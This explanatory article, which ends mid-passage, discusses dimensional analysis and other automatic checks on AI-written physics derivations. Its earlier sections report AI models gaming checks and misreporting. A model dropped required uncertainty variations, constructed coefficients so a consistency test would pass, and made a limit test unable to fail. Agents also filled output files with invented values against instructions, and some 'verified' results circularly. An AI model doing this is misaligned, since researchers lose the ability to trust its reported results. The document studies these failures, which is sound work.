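# Units, types and formal checks as guardrails on AI-generated scientific claims

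## What goes wrong in AI-written derivations, and what an automatic check is

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time, after training on an enormous body of writing. The best-known families are Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI) and Gemini (Google). Many models can now also run code and search the web, and people usually call these agents. Scientists use them to find papers and edit prose, but also to derive formulas, compute predictions and assess whether a result from one field applies to another.

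A derivation is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a result, each following from earlier ones by mathematics or an accepted law of nature. A reader who accepts the assumptions and finds no fault in the steps must accept the result, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A *cross-domain analogy* is the claim that a formula or result from one field holds in another once its quantities are renamed. Some analogies are exact. For example, the equation for heat spreading along a metal rod also describes dye spreading along a tube of still water, with concentration in place of temperature. Other analogies fail, even though the renaming is just as easy to write down.

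Models produce derivations faster than experts can read them, and some are wrong. A worse problem is the *fabricated derivation*, which looks like a derivation but whose steps do not produce its result or were never carried out. These problems have led to interest in having machines do part of the reading. A *check* is a mechanical procedure that takes an encoded claim and accepts it, rejects it or reports that the result is inconclusive. A person or program must first encode the claim in a form the procedure can read, such as code, a list of units or a formal language, and the check applies only to the encoded version.

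A *false acceptance* is a wrong claim that a check accepts, and a *false rejection* is a right claim that it rejects. False rejections can have trivial causes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading program that gave no credit for the rope tension $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

Even a check that never errs in either way may leave the important question open, because of the difference between verification and validation. *Verification* establishes that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, or that code solves its equations correctly. *Validation* establishes that the assumptions or equations describe the real system. Take the textbook formula for the time a pendulum needs to swing back and forth,

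$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the string and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The derivation assumes small swings. A program can verify every line of it, and a pendulum released from the horizontal will still take about 18% longer than the formula gives, because the assumption does not describe that pendulum.

There are four kinds of automatic check on scientific claims. Dimensional analysis tests whether the terms an equation adds or equates are the same kind of physical quantity. Some programming languages include units in an expression's type, the label that determines which operations are allowed, and reject a program that adds metres to seconds. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Simulation computes a system's behaviour numerically and compares the result with the formula. All four are mostly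 forms of verification, and validation requires a comparison with the real system at some point.

### A supervised calculation with Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, has given an unusually detailed account of the errors such checks would have to catch. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025, and Anthropic published his description of it in March 2026.

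The problem came from particle physics. The C-parameter is a single number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The theory of the strong nuclear force predicts how often each value should occur, but only through approximations, and the usual ones break down at a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder. The fix, called resummation, is to add up an infinite series of terms, because the terms there grow too large to stop after the first few. Schwartz chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and therefore check every step. He puts it at the level of a second-year graduate student.

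His rules allowed him to use only text prompts, so he could not edit files or paste in his own calculations. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 of the 102 tasks in the plan and written a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots. By the time he read the draft, it looked professional and its plots matched expectations.

Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors that made them differ. Most of these mistakes were small, and Claude could fix them once he pointed them out. The problem with the uncertainty band was more serious. The band shows how much a prediction changes when certain arbitrary scales in the calculation are varied, and he had asked for the three standard variations, called hard, jet and soft. Claude dropped the hard variations because they came out too large, then adjusted the curve because it was not smooth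 enough. The resulting plot looked excellent and much like the correct one that went into the paper, so he could tell almost nothing from its appearance about whether it had been calculated.

Expanding a resummed formula in powers of the coupling strength must reproduce the terms that physicists calculate directly at each fixed order. Schwartz asked Claude to confirm this, and it kept producing "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. When he objected, Claude conceded that it had constructed the coefficients to satisfy the consistency condition. In the code, Claude also replaced a formula with a simpler product that gives the right expression in one limit whatever the physics, so a test of that limit could not have failed.

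The worst error was at the very beginning. The whole paper rests on a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into pieces that one can calculate separately, and Claude had copied that formula from a different physical system without modifying it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the error at first and needed hours to identify it. He fixed it with a short prompt telling the model that one part of the formula was wrong and that it had to calculate a new ingredient from first principles, which it then did.

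Apart from an expert's suspicion, tests that are routine in the field exposed the errors. One is renormalization group invariance, the requirement that a physical prediction must not depend on an arbitrary reference scale that the theorist introduces. Another is the comparison with fixed-order limits described above. Each test revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude could not identify which tests to run, but took about five minutes over each once he had told it. He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught errors in each other's work, and agreement among all three was a good sign but not a guarantee, because in a few places all three had missed the same terms, including a stray $\log(4\pi)$ that comes from a standard convention for removing infinities.

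This account covers one project with one supervisor and a model that is now several generations behind, and it includes no error count. The project produced a paper with a new factorization theorem, which appeared on 5 January 2026 after two weeks of work. Schwartz thinks the work would have taken him three to five months alone.

### Six kinds of error

Different checks catch different mistakes, so it helps to sort mistakes by what is wrong with them. The pendulum formula can illustrate each kind.

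| Kind of error | What it would look like for the pendulum |
|---|---|
| Wrong dimension | $T = 2\pi\sqrt{g/\ell}$, which is a number per second and not a time |
| Wrong number or sign | $T = \pi\sqrt{\ell/g}$ |
| Invalid step | The text loses a factor of 2 early on and regains it later for no reason; the final formula is right |
| Invented result | A table of simulated periods that no simulation produced |
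| Wrong premise | The small-swing formula for a pendulum released from the horizontal |
| Formula carried over from another system | The same formula for a solid rod hinged at one end, whose period is really $2\pi\sqrt{2\ell/3g}$ |

The last two entries overlap, because carrying a formula over from one system to another assumes that the two are alike. A separate entry for carried-over formulas is still useful because they are correct somewhere, often in a published paper, and look correct to anyone who knows them from there. Bad cross-domain analogies also fail by carrying over a formula that doesn't hold in the new system.

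Claude's factorization formula belongs in the bottom row. The smoothed band and the made-up coefficients are invented results, and the missing $\log(4\pi)$ is a wrong number. Schwartz also found an invalid step in the draft, an underived claim that soft radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to its energy. When Claude did the derivation, the dependence was quadratic. None of the errors he describes is clearly a dimensional error.

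### Invented results and hollow derivations

There is no good estimate of how often AI agents invent results. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest description of how this happens. Six agents received 30 published physics papers, each built on a substantial computation, and had to redo the computation from scratch. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, which provided reference data. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, with 78% for understanding the method and 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any paper, which required at least 90% on every criterion.

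In "several tasks" (the paper gives no number) the agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into an error or slow convergence, and then filled the output files with values from a simplified formula or values set by hand. The instructions explicitly forbade this. In one task the figures came from exponential curves with decay constants hard-coded in the plotting script instead of from the simulation, and several of them were off by orders of magnitude. The files had the right format, so a check can only catch this by tracing the numbers to the program that should have produced them or by recomputing them.

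Ordinary slips were more common in the same tasks and hardly easier to spot. One agent's program left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which moved a laser pulse from time zero to −500 femtoseconds and left the output window practically empty. Another agent took the symbol $k$ for a parameter from modern software libraries, when in the original paper it was the tension of the "string" that binds quarks. Many such programs finished without an error message, and Qiu and colleagues found that the agents almost never reasoned backwards from a strange output to its cause.

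A derivation can also reach the right answer without supporting it. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models 75 problems from quantum field theory, the theory of elementary particles and their interactions, in the autumn of 2026. They graded the answers and checked whether the written reasoning supported them. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that simplifies to a constant, then stated the correct result, which depends on a parameter $\lambda$, and remarked that many references confirm it. Averaged over the models, 7.2% of correct answers had reasoning that did not support them. The rate was 20 to 40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures are rough because another model, Claude Opus 5, did the judging, and on a sample of 60 responses it agreed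 with human experts about the reasoning only 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the correctness of the answers.

### Wrong premises and borrowed formulas

Several studies have sorted wrong answers by cause, though none uses exactly the six kinds above. *PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on research tasks made from 100 recent theoretical and computational papers in *Physical Review Letters*. The models had a code interpreter but no web search, and each tried every task five times. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.27 out of 100.

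For most of the models, 45 to 55% of the errors were conceptual or formulaic, meaning an unsuitable theoretical model or formula. Calculation errors made up about 20 to 30%. Derivation errors, which include spurious formulas and invented assumptions, accounted for 8 to 13%, though in high-energy physics the share rose to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for ByteDance's Doubao. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with 64% of its errors classed as "incomplete". Miao and colleagues report that these failures often involved repeated attempts at a derivation, with unsupported assumptions added to keep it looking consistent. These could also count as derivation errors, so the categories are not sharply separated. Even so, the most common failure for most models was starting from the wrong physics, and an algebra checker would pass much of what followed.

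Newer models start from the wrong physics less often. In the quantum field theory study, conceptual errors made up 47.2% of the failures in the weaker half of the models and 23.4% in the stronger half. Over the same range, what Liu and colleagues call strong-prior errors rose from 13.4% to 23.4%. In these a familiar textbook result displaces the one that the problem asks for. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for instance, had to compute a conserved charge under a normalization that the problem fixed. It derived the right expression,

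$$\frac{Q}{e} + \frac{\theta e g}{8\pi^2},$$

and then multiplied it by $e$ so that the first term would become the conventional electric charge. Calculation errors stayed near a fifth in both halves, and answers in the wrong form or to a slightly different question made up most of the rest.

The share of failures rose, not their number. Twelve of the 39 models scored above 95%, and one, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved every problem. The published accuracies imply some 65 to 75 wrong answers for the whole stronger half, so 23.4% is perhaps sixteen answers. A model also sorted the failures. But models show the same habit elsewhere. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes a four-dimensional black-hole problem whose closest published relative is five-dimensional. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Claude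 Opus 5.5 took its initial data from a relevant paper, although the prompt specified different data. It did not make that mistake without web access.

Agents that have to plan the research themselves can also produce correct numbers without meeting a task's other requirements, and a check of the numbers alone would not catch this. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own past projects into 56 tasks, each requiring both numerical results and a manuscript. 22 models each attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed most often, in 46 of 168 runs (27.4%). Its numbers were right in 45.8% of runs, but some of those runs failed because they missed requirements that the physicists considered essential to the science.

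The physicists also read the 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting and labelled the 143 that had failed, often with several labels each. Insufficiently rigorous reasoning appeared in 48%, a lack of physical intuition in 34%, problems with the literature in 27% and failure to follow instructions in 26%. Plain physics mistakes were less common than any of these. Among the failures of rigour, You and colleagues single out circular self-verification, in which the agent's test of its result depends on the same wrong assumption as the result and so cannot expose it. They do not say how many of the 48% were of this kind. Claude's self-satisfying coefficients, a year earlier, were an example of the same problem. An agent's report that it checked its work is therefore very little evidence until somebody knows what the check assumed.

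### Errors in the marking and in the experts' own answers

Some of these failure rates are too high, because automatic graders are also checks and can reject correct answers. Ansari and colleagues had faculty and graduate researchers review physics problems that frontier models had apparently got wrong. In four sets of test problems, they examined all 250 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt. The question or reference answer was defective in 143 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and only 12 were real physics errors. Two further sets, which the experts audited differently, bring the total to 19 real errors in 308 cases.

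Correcting the material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. The 87.5% covers only the 54 of CritPt's 70 challenges that the experts reviewed and kept.

The audit covered only questions on which every attempt had failed, so 12 in 250 is not the model's error rate. A faulty answer key makes every attempt fail, but the audit left out sound questions that the model got wrong only some of the time. After all corrections, about one in five attempts on the Humanity's Last Exam questions was still wrong. Among the questions the model kept missing, Ansari and colleagues found cases where it applied correct results outside their scope. In three of four attempts at one problem, it took a minus sign from a paper that computes a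 related but different quantity, for which the sign is correct, and so got the sign wrong in its own answer. In every attempt at another problem, it treated the landing points of a projectile's fragments as if the fragments landed at the same moment.

The study casts doubt on error shares from graders that nobody has audited. When people checked the grading in FrontierPhysics, they found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures, and correcting them raised Astra's pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

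On fresh, well-posed problems, the best models now make few mistakes. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without. Two of the additional failures without search were problems it wrongly dismissed as impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without search. The agents ran each problem only once per condition, so a difference of two or three problems means little. Every agent failed the problem that Astra missed with search, which was to find a differential equation that would generate a given curve. Solving it required bending the terms of the question.

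Astra's score at first seemed lower, at nearly 90%, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). When the organizers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its answer was that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked again and agreed in every case. If the early figure is accurate, four or five of the fifty reference answers were wrong, on problems that specialists had chosen from their own work. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote one of those answers, now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day and gets comments on nearly all of them.

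On FrontierPhysics, the same model, in the same Codex software and at its highest effort setting, got the numbers right in 39.3% of runs and passed in 23.2%. The FrontierPhysics tasks are longer, and the two results are not strictly comparable. But in TheoPhysEval a physicist had already chosen the quantity to compute and most of the assumptions, while FrontierPhysics left many of those choices to the agent.

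## How a dimensional check works and which errors it misses

Dimensional analysis is the oldest of the four checks and the easiest to run. It needs a formula and a list of what kind of quantity each symbol stands for, and a program can do it in a fraction of a second.

### Units, dimensions and exponents

The value of a physical quantity is a number times a unit. NIST's *SP 330*, the American edition of the official guide to the metric system, gives the example of a particle that moves at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. The speed is the same in either unit, and both units are a length divided by a time, which is the dimension of speed.

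The JCGM, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a dimension as a product of powers of base quantities, without any numerical factor. There are seven base quantities, but most of mechanics needs only length, mass and time. Since only the exponents matter, a dimension can be written as a list, or vector, of exponents. In the order (length, mass, time), speed is (1, 0, −1), acceleration is (1, 0, −2), force is (1, 1, −2) and energy is (2, 1, −2). A pure number is dimensionless, so its vector is (0, 0, 0).

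*The Physical Basis of Dimensional Analysis* (Sonin, 2001) explains that the exponents in a quantity's dimensions determine how its numerical value changes when the units change. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the value of a length by 100 and the value of an area by 100², but doesn't change the value of a mass.

The rules for combining dimensions are short:

| Operation | What it requires | Dimension of the result |
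|---|---|---|
| $ab$, or the integral $\int a\,db$ | nothing | add the two vectors |
| $a/b$, or the derivative $da/db$ | nothing | subtract the second vector from the first |
| $a^p$ | $p$ is a pure number | multiply the vector by $p$ |
| $a+b$, $a-b$, $a=b$ | both vectors are the same | that same vector |
| $e^a$, $\ln a$, $\sin a$ | $a$ is dimensionless | (0, 0, 0) |

A derivative follows the rule for quotients because it is the limit of a quotient. The exponent in $e^a$ must be dimensionless because the series $e^a = 1 + a + a^2/2 + \dots$ would add a number, a length and an area if $a$ were a length. Logarithms can cause false rejections. The difference $\ln p_2 - \ln p_1$ of two pressures is valid because it equals $\ln(p_2/p_1)$, and the ratio is dimensionless, but a program that checks each logarithm separately rejects it.

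Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, wrote these rules in Lean and proved that dimensions form an Abelian group under multiplication. This means the order of multiplication doesn't matter, multiplying by the dimension of a pure number changes nothing, and every dimension has an inverse that cancels it. Addition needed special treatment because a length plus a length has the dimension of length, rather than twice that dimension.

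### Running the check on a formula

Suppose someone throws a stone straight down at speed $u$ from a height $h$. Ignoring the air, it reaches the ground at a speed $v$ given by

$$v^2 = u^2 + 2gh.$$

Suppose a text has $2gt$ instead of $2gh$, where $t$ is the time of the fall. The program first turns the formula into a tree, with the equals sign at the top, the operations at the branches and the symbols at the ends. It then looks up the dimension of each symbol and works up the tree, applying one rule at each branch.

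| Part of the tree | Wrong formula, with $2gt$ | Right formula, with $2gh$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v^2$ | (2, 0, −2) | (2, 0, −2) |
| $u^2$ | (2, 0, −2) | (2, 0, −2) |
| $g$ | (1, 0, −2) | (1, 0, −2) |
| $t$ or $h$ | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| $2gt$ or $2gh$ | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −2) |
| the plus sign | the vectors differ: reject | (2, 0, −2) |
| the equals sign | not reached | the vectors agree: accept |

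The rejection also narrows the error to one of the two terms being added. The program uses no information about falling stones, but it does depend on the list of symbols. If the list defines $t$ as a height, the wrong formula passes.

### Why a law has to be homogeneous

A dimensional check tests whether an equation satisfies *dimensional homogeneity*, the rule that terms which are added or equated must have the same dimension. The rule holds because people choose the units, and a physical law can't depend on that choice. Sonin imagines a man whose mass in kilograms equals his height in inches. If both numbers are 70, the "law" that mass equals height holds for him in those units but fails if his mass is measured in pounds, which gives 154.

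Suppose two quantities have equal numerical values $A$ and $B$, and their dimensions contain length to the powers $a$ and $b$. If we make the unit of length $n$ times smaller, the values become $n^a A$ and $n^b B$. Unless both are zero, they stay equal for every $n$ only if $a = b$. The same holds for mass and time, so an equation between nonzero quantities of different dimensions can be true in one system of units but not in all.

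This argument has a small gap, which Bridgman (1922), in *Dimensional Analysis*, pointed out. A body falling from rest has speed $v = gt$ after falling a distance $s = \tfrac12 gt^2$. Adding the two equations gives

$$v + s = gt + \tfrac12 gt^2,$$

which is true in any units although it adds a speed to a distance. Homogeneity is strictly necessary only when the quantities have no other relation between them. The check would reject Bridgman's equation, and this would be a false rejection, but not one that matters much in practice. Anyone who wrote such an equation could split it back into its homogeneous parts.

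The far more serious problem is that many false equations are homogeneous, just as true laws are, and so pass the check. A change of units multiplies both sides of any homogeneous equation by the same factor, whether or not the equation is true.

### The Buckingham Pi theorem and the pendulum

The same reasoning can narrow down a formula before anyone has derived it. The standard result is the Buckingham Pi theorem, named after Edgar Buckingham, who published a paper on it in 1914. Vaschy in 1892 and Riabouchinsky in 1911 had already published it independently, according to a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare.

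Take $n$ quantities $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that satisfy some relation which does not depend on the units. Write their dimension vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, and let $r$ be its rank, the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others. The theorem states that the relation is equivalent to one of the form

$$\Phi(\Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_{n-r}) = 0,$$

where each $\Pi$ is a *dimensionless group*, a product of powers of the quantities in which all dimensions cancel.

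A product $q_1^{a_1} \cdots q_n^{a_n}$ has the dimension vector $Da$, where the columns of $D$ are the dimension vectors of the quantities and $a$ is the list of powers. The product is dimensionless when $Da = 0$, which has $n - r$ independent solutions, where $r$ is the rank of $D$. The relation can be written using only these dimensionless groups because we can choose units in which $r$ quantities with independent dimensions all have the value 1. The relation still holds in those units, and the values of the other $n - r$ quantities are then equal to dimensionless groups.

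For the pendulum, suppose that the period $T$ can depend on the length $\ell$, the mass $m$ of the bob, the acceleration $g$ and the angle $\theta_0$ from which it starts. With columns in the order $T, \ell, m, g, \theta_0$ and rows for length, mass and time,

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is 3, so there are $5 - 3 = 2$ groups. A product $T^a \ell^b m^c g^d \theta_0^e$ is dimensionless when

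$$b + d = 0, \qquad c = 0, \qquad a - 2d = 0.$$

The middle equation removes the mass: no other quantity on the list contains mass, so nothing could cancel it. Setting $a = 1$ and $e = 0$ gives $d = \tfrac12$ and $b = -\tfrac12$, and the angle is a group by itself. The result is

$$T\sqrt{g/\ell} = f(\theta_0).$$

The dimensions alone show that quadrupling $\ell$ doubles the period on any planet and with any bob, but they don't determine the function $f$. Its value is close to $2\pi$ for small swings and about 7.42 for a release from the horizontal, and the difference between the two is the 18% discrepancy in the textbook formula. Finding those values takes mechanics or a simulation. Hanche-Olsen (2004) shows that measuring time in units of $\sqrt{\ell/g}$ reduces the equation of motion to $\ddot\theta + \sin\theta = 0$, which still has to be solved but contains no length, mass or gravity.

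The formula subtracts the rank of the matrix because subtracting the number of base quantities can give the wrong answer. Without the mass, the list has four quantities, and subtracting three base quantities would predict one group. But the mass row of the matrix is now all zeros, so the rank is 2 and there are still two groups. Bridgman's version subtracts the number of base units and treats such cases as exceptions.

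The weak point is the list of quantities. In an online tutorial, jsd (2007) notes that the pendulum list leaves out friction, the elasticity of the rod, the speed of sound and the radius of the Earth, among other things. Each is negligible for an ordinary pendulum, but recognizing that requires knowledge of physics. Bridgman's advice is to imagine writing down the equations of motion and to list every quantity that would appear in them.

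Dimensional analysis sometimes reveals that a variable is missing from the list. Bridgman tries to find the time two bodies take to orbit each other from their masses and the distance between them. No combination of these has the dimensions of time, so something must be missing, in this case the gravitational constant. He worried about less obvious omissions that nobody would notice until "a Quebec bridge falls down". Leaving $\theta_0$ off the pendulum list is one of these. The analysis then gives $T\sqrt{g/\ell} = \text{constant}$, which is dimensionally homogeneous but wrong for large swings.

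### Wrong formulas that pass

The formula for the falling stone can be wrong in several ways and still have consistent dimensions. The simplest error is a wrong numerical factor, such as $v^2 = u^2 + gh$. The predictions of two theories can differ only by such a factor. When light passes a body of mass $M$ at a distance $b$, it bends by a small angle $\alpha GM/c^2b$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. Newton's theory gives $\alpha = 2$ and general relativity gives $\alpha = 4$. Both formulas pass a dimensional check, but experiments agree with 4 to within 0.02%, according to Physics Today's *Dynamic similarity the dimensionless science*.

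People make this kind of mistake in published work without any help from AI. In 2024 a paper in the journal *Chemosphere* reported flame retardants in black plastic household items, and headlines urged people to throw out their kitchen tools. The paper compared an estimated intake of one retardant, BDE-209, with the official US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For an adult of 60 kilograms, the sum is

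$$60\ \text{kg} \times 7{,}000\ \frac{\text{ng}}{\text{kg} \cdot \text{day}} = 420{,}000\ \frac{\text{ng}}{\text{day}}.$$

The paper gave the reference dose as 42,000 nanograms per day. The kilograms cancel when the dose per kilogram is multiplied by body weight, so the units are right, but the number is too small by a factor of ten. The estimated intake of 34,700 nanograms per day therefore seemed close to the reference dose, when it was about 8% of it. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, changed the sentence to say that the intake was an order of magnitude lower than the reference dose, and maintained that the paper's overall conclusion was unaffected.

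The intake was also wrong. In a second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) explained that they had misread a formula from an earlier study of cooking utensils, and reduced the estimate to 7,900 nanograms per day, or about 2% of the reference dose. They stressed that the study's purpose was to find out whether the products contained flame retardants, not whether the exposure was unacceptable. According to Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction*, the industrial chemist Mark Jones argued in an accompanying letter that errors remained. A program that redid the multiplication would have caught the factor of ten, but the misread formula was harder to catch because someone had to compare it with the earlier study.

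Signs and missing terms pass just as easily. The equation $v^2 = u^2 - 2gh$ is right for a stone thrown upwards that has risen to a height $h$, and $v^2 = 2gh$ is right for a stone that someone simply drops. Both are wrong for the stone thrown downwards. Bobbin and colleagues provide a real case in their treatment of the Lennard-Jones potential,

$$V = 4\varepsilon\,(s^{12} - s^{6}) \quad \text{with } s = \sigma/r,$$

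a standard formula for the energy of two molecules at a distance $r$. They prove a correct expression for its derivative $dV/dr$, and a comment in the code describes the theorem as showing the force between the molecules. The force is actually minus that derivative, and the dimension is the same either way.

The check also can't catch wrong exponents in this formula. Since $\sigma/r$ is a ratio of two lengths, replacing 12 with 11 leaves $V$ an energy. More generally, multiplying any term by any function of a dimensionless group won't make the formula fail.

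Formulas borrowed from a different setting often pass a dimensional check but give the wrong answer. Long waves on shallow water of depth $d$ travel at $\sqrt{gd}$, while the speed of waves on deep water depends on their wavelength $\lambda$ and is $\sqrt{g\lambda/2\pi}$. The two formulas differ only by a function of the dimensionless ratio $d/\lambda$, so both pass the check at any depth. For waves 100 metres long on an ocean 4,000 metres deep, the shallow-water formula gives about 198 metres per second, but the correct speed is 12.5.

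Quantities of different kinds can also have the same dimension, as the notes to the JCGM's definition of dimension state. Torque, the turning effect of a force, is a force times a distance, and so is energy. The definition doesn't take into account whether a quantity has a direction. Turning a stiff bolt through an angle $\theta$ against a torque $\tau$ takes the energy $W = \tau\theta$. An angle in radians is dimensionless, so a text that omits it and gives $W = \tau$ still passes the check. With a torque of 20 newton-metres, a full turn takes about 126 joules, but the wrong formula gives 20.

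### What is left when $c = \hbar = 1$

Theorists in particle physics usually choose units in which the speed of light $c$ and the reduced Planck constant $\hbar$, which sets the scale of quantum effects, both equal 1. They then leave both out of their equations. This is convenient, but a dimensional check loses most of its ability to catch errors.

With $c = 1$, a length and a time have the same dimension. With $\hbar = 1$ as well, both are the inverse of an energy. A dimension that used to need three exponents $(a, b, c')$ for length, mass and time now needs only the single exponent

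$$b - a - c',$$

which is a power of energy. Mass, momentum and energy all have the exponent 1, length and time have −1, and speed has 0. In ordinary units an equation has to satisfy three conditions, one for each base quantity, and here it has to satisfy only one. The check still rejects $E = m^2$. But it accepts a momentum in place of an energy, or a particle's lifetime in place of the distance it travels, and any power of a speed can slip in or drop out.

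Particle theorists generally choose the unit of electric charge so that charge is a pure number too. A dimensional check would therefore have missed the stray factor of $e$ that Kimi K3 multiplied into its conserved charge. If a theorist also sets the gravitational constant to 1, as some work on quantum gravity does, no dimensions remain and every formula passes the check.

Putting $c$ and $\hbar$ back at the end of a derivation does not restore the full dimensional check. Restoring them in an equation $A = B$ means finding powers $p$ and $q$ that give $A$ and $Bc^p\hbar^q$ the same dimension. Such powers exist for every equation that passes the one-exponent check, true or false, so this step catches no additional errors. To get the full check, the derivation has to carry both constants from its first line.

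Even in ordinary units, the number of dimensions is partly a matter of choice, and so is the strictness of the check. Sonin points out that force could have its own base unit, such as the pull of a standard spring. Newton's law would then be $F = kma$, where $k$ is a universal constant with a dimension. Choosing the unit of force so that $k = 1$ gives the familiar $F = ma$ and removes one base quantity.

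### The inserted constant

The largest loophole remains open in any system of units. Take any relation $A = B$, however false, between two quantities of different dimensions. Write $[A]$ and $[B]$ for their dimension vectors, and insert a constant $\kappa$ whose vector is $[A] - [B]$. Then

$$[\kappa B] = [\kappa] + [B] = [A] - [B] + [B] = [A],$$

so $A = \kappa B$ is homogeneous and the check accepts it. If $B$ is a sum of terms with different dimensions, each term gets a constant of its own. The numbers need not change either: in the units where the author first wrote $A = B$, one can set $\kappa = 1$. The claim that a pendulum's period equals its mass fails the check, but the claim that $T = \kappa m$, with $\kappa$ in seconds per kilogram, passes.

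A dimensional check can also miss a constant inserted into a ratio. In jsd's example, someone defines the "longivity" of an object as its length divided by one inch. This is a pure number, about 12 for a violin string, so the check allows it in an exponential or a logarithm. But if every length in the world tripled, longivity would triple too, which a truly dimensionless quantity would not do. It would triple because the definition inserts a fixed length, the inch, that has nothing to do with the violin.

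Forbidding such constants would not work, because good physics uses them routinely. Sonin describes someone who knows no mechanics, drops objects in a vacuum chamber in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and finds that $x = 4.91t^2$ fits every fall, with $x$ in metres and $t$ in seconds. The formula is correct, but a check that treats 4.91 as a pure number rejects it. Sonin's remedy, taken from Bridgman, is to replace each number with an unknown constant, give it whatever dimension makes the equation homogeneous, and read off its value. This gives $x = ct^2$ with $c = 4.91$ metres per second squared, which is half the acceleration due to gravity. The same procedure also makes $T = \kappa m$ pass the check.

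The two constants differ in how they behave outside the equations that introduced them. One test is to measure each constant again under different conditions. A pendulum one metre long with a half-kilogram bob has a period of about two seconds, so $\kappa$ is about 4 seconds per kilogram. With a one-kilogram bob on the same string, the period is still about two seconds, so $\kappa$ is about 2 seconds per kilogram. A constant that needs a new value for every pendulum only records the data. Sonin's $c$ has the same value for every object in the chamber.

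We can trust a constant more if it also appears in other laws. Sonin gives a formula for air pressure at a height $z$ above the ground, $p = ae^{-bz}$, in which $b = 0.00012$ per metre comes from fitting the data. If that fit were the only support for $b$, it would be no better than $\kappa$, but the physics of gases also gives $b = \mu g/kT_a$, where $\mu$ is the average mass of an air molecule, $T_a$ is the temperature of the air and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At 15 °C this comes to 0.00012 per metre, using measurements that don't involve pressure at different heights. Boltzmann's constant appears wherever physics connects heat with the motion of particles, and the metric system now uses its exact value to define the kelvin.

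Neither test is part of dimensional analysis. Both need data from outside the formula, so a program that encounters an unfamiliar constant should report that it cannot judge the claim, rather than assign the constant a dimension that balances the equation. Bridgman thought mastering a field more or less meant finding a small set of constants that covers all its phenomena. In 1922 he judged that biology still needed about as many constants as it had variables, and that dimensional analysis was therefore no use there.

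## Assigning dimensions to text and code written by a model

The check on the falling-stone formula started from a list that gave the dimension of every symbol. When a language model writes a derivation or a program, there is often no such list, so a person or another model has to make one. The whole procedure then has five stages:

1. Extract the symbols and turn each formula into a tree.
2. Assign a dimension to every symbol.
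3. Propagate the dimensions up the tree.
4. Report any place where they disagree.
5. Revise the formula or the assignments and run the check again.

A program can propagate and compare dimensions mechanically, but assigning them requires knowing what each symbol means. When a check finds a mismatch, either the formula or the assignment may be wrong.

People have assigned dimensions to old scientific code by hand. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) labelled parts of a widely used weather model using comments in the code and, where those ran out, textbooks and papers. Adding 25 labels to one 127-line file revealed a contradiction among the variables that held intermediate results for wind speed. A program can infer many labels from the others. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) reports that this cut the labelling work by about 80% in a set of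 small Fortran programs. But each label still added by hand then determines several others, so a mistake in one spreads to them.

### How one wrong assignment misleads the check

The Reynolds number is a dimensionless group that indicates whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. For a fluid of density $\rho$ and dynamic viscosity $\mu$ moving at speed $v$ through a pipe of diameter $D$, it is $\rho vD/\mu$. A second quantity, the kinematic viscosity, equals $\mu/\rho$ and has a different dimension. Suppose a text describes $\mu$ only as "viscosity", and whoever makes the list enters the dimension of the kinematic kind. In the order (length, mass, time), the check gives:

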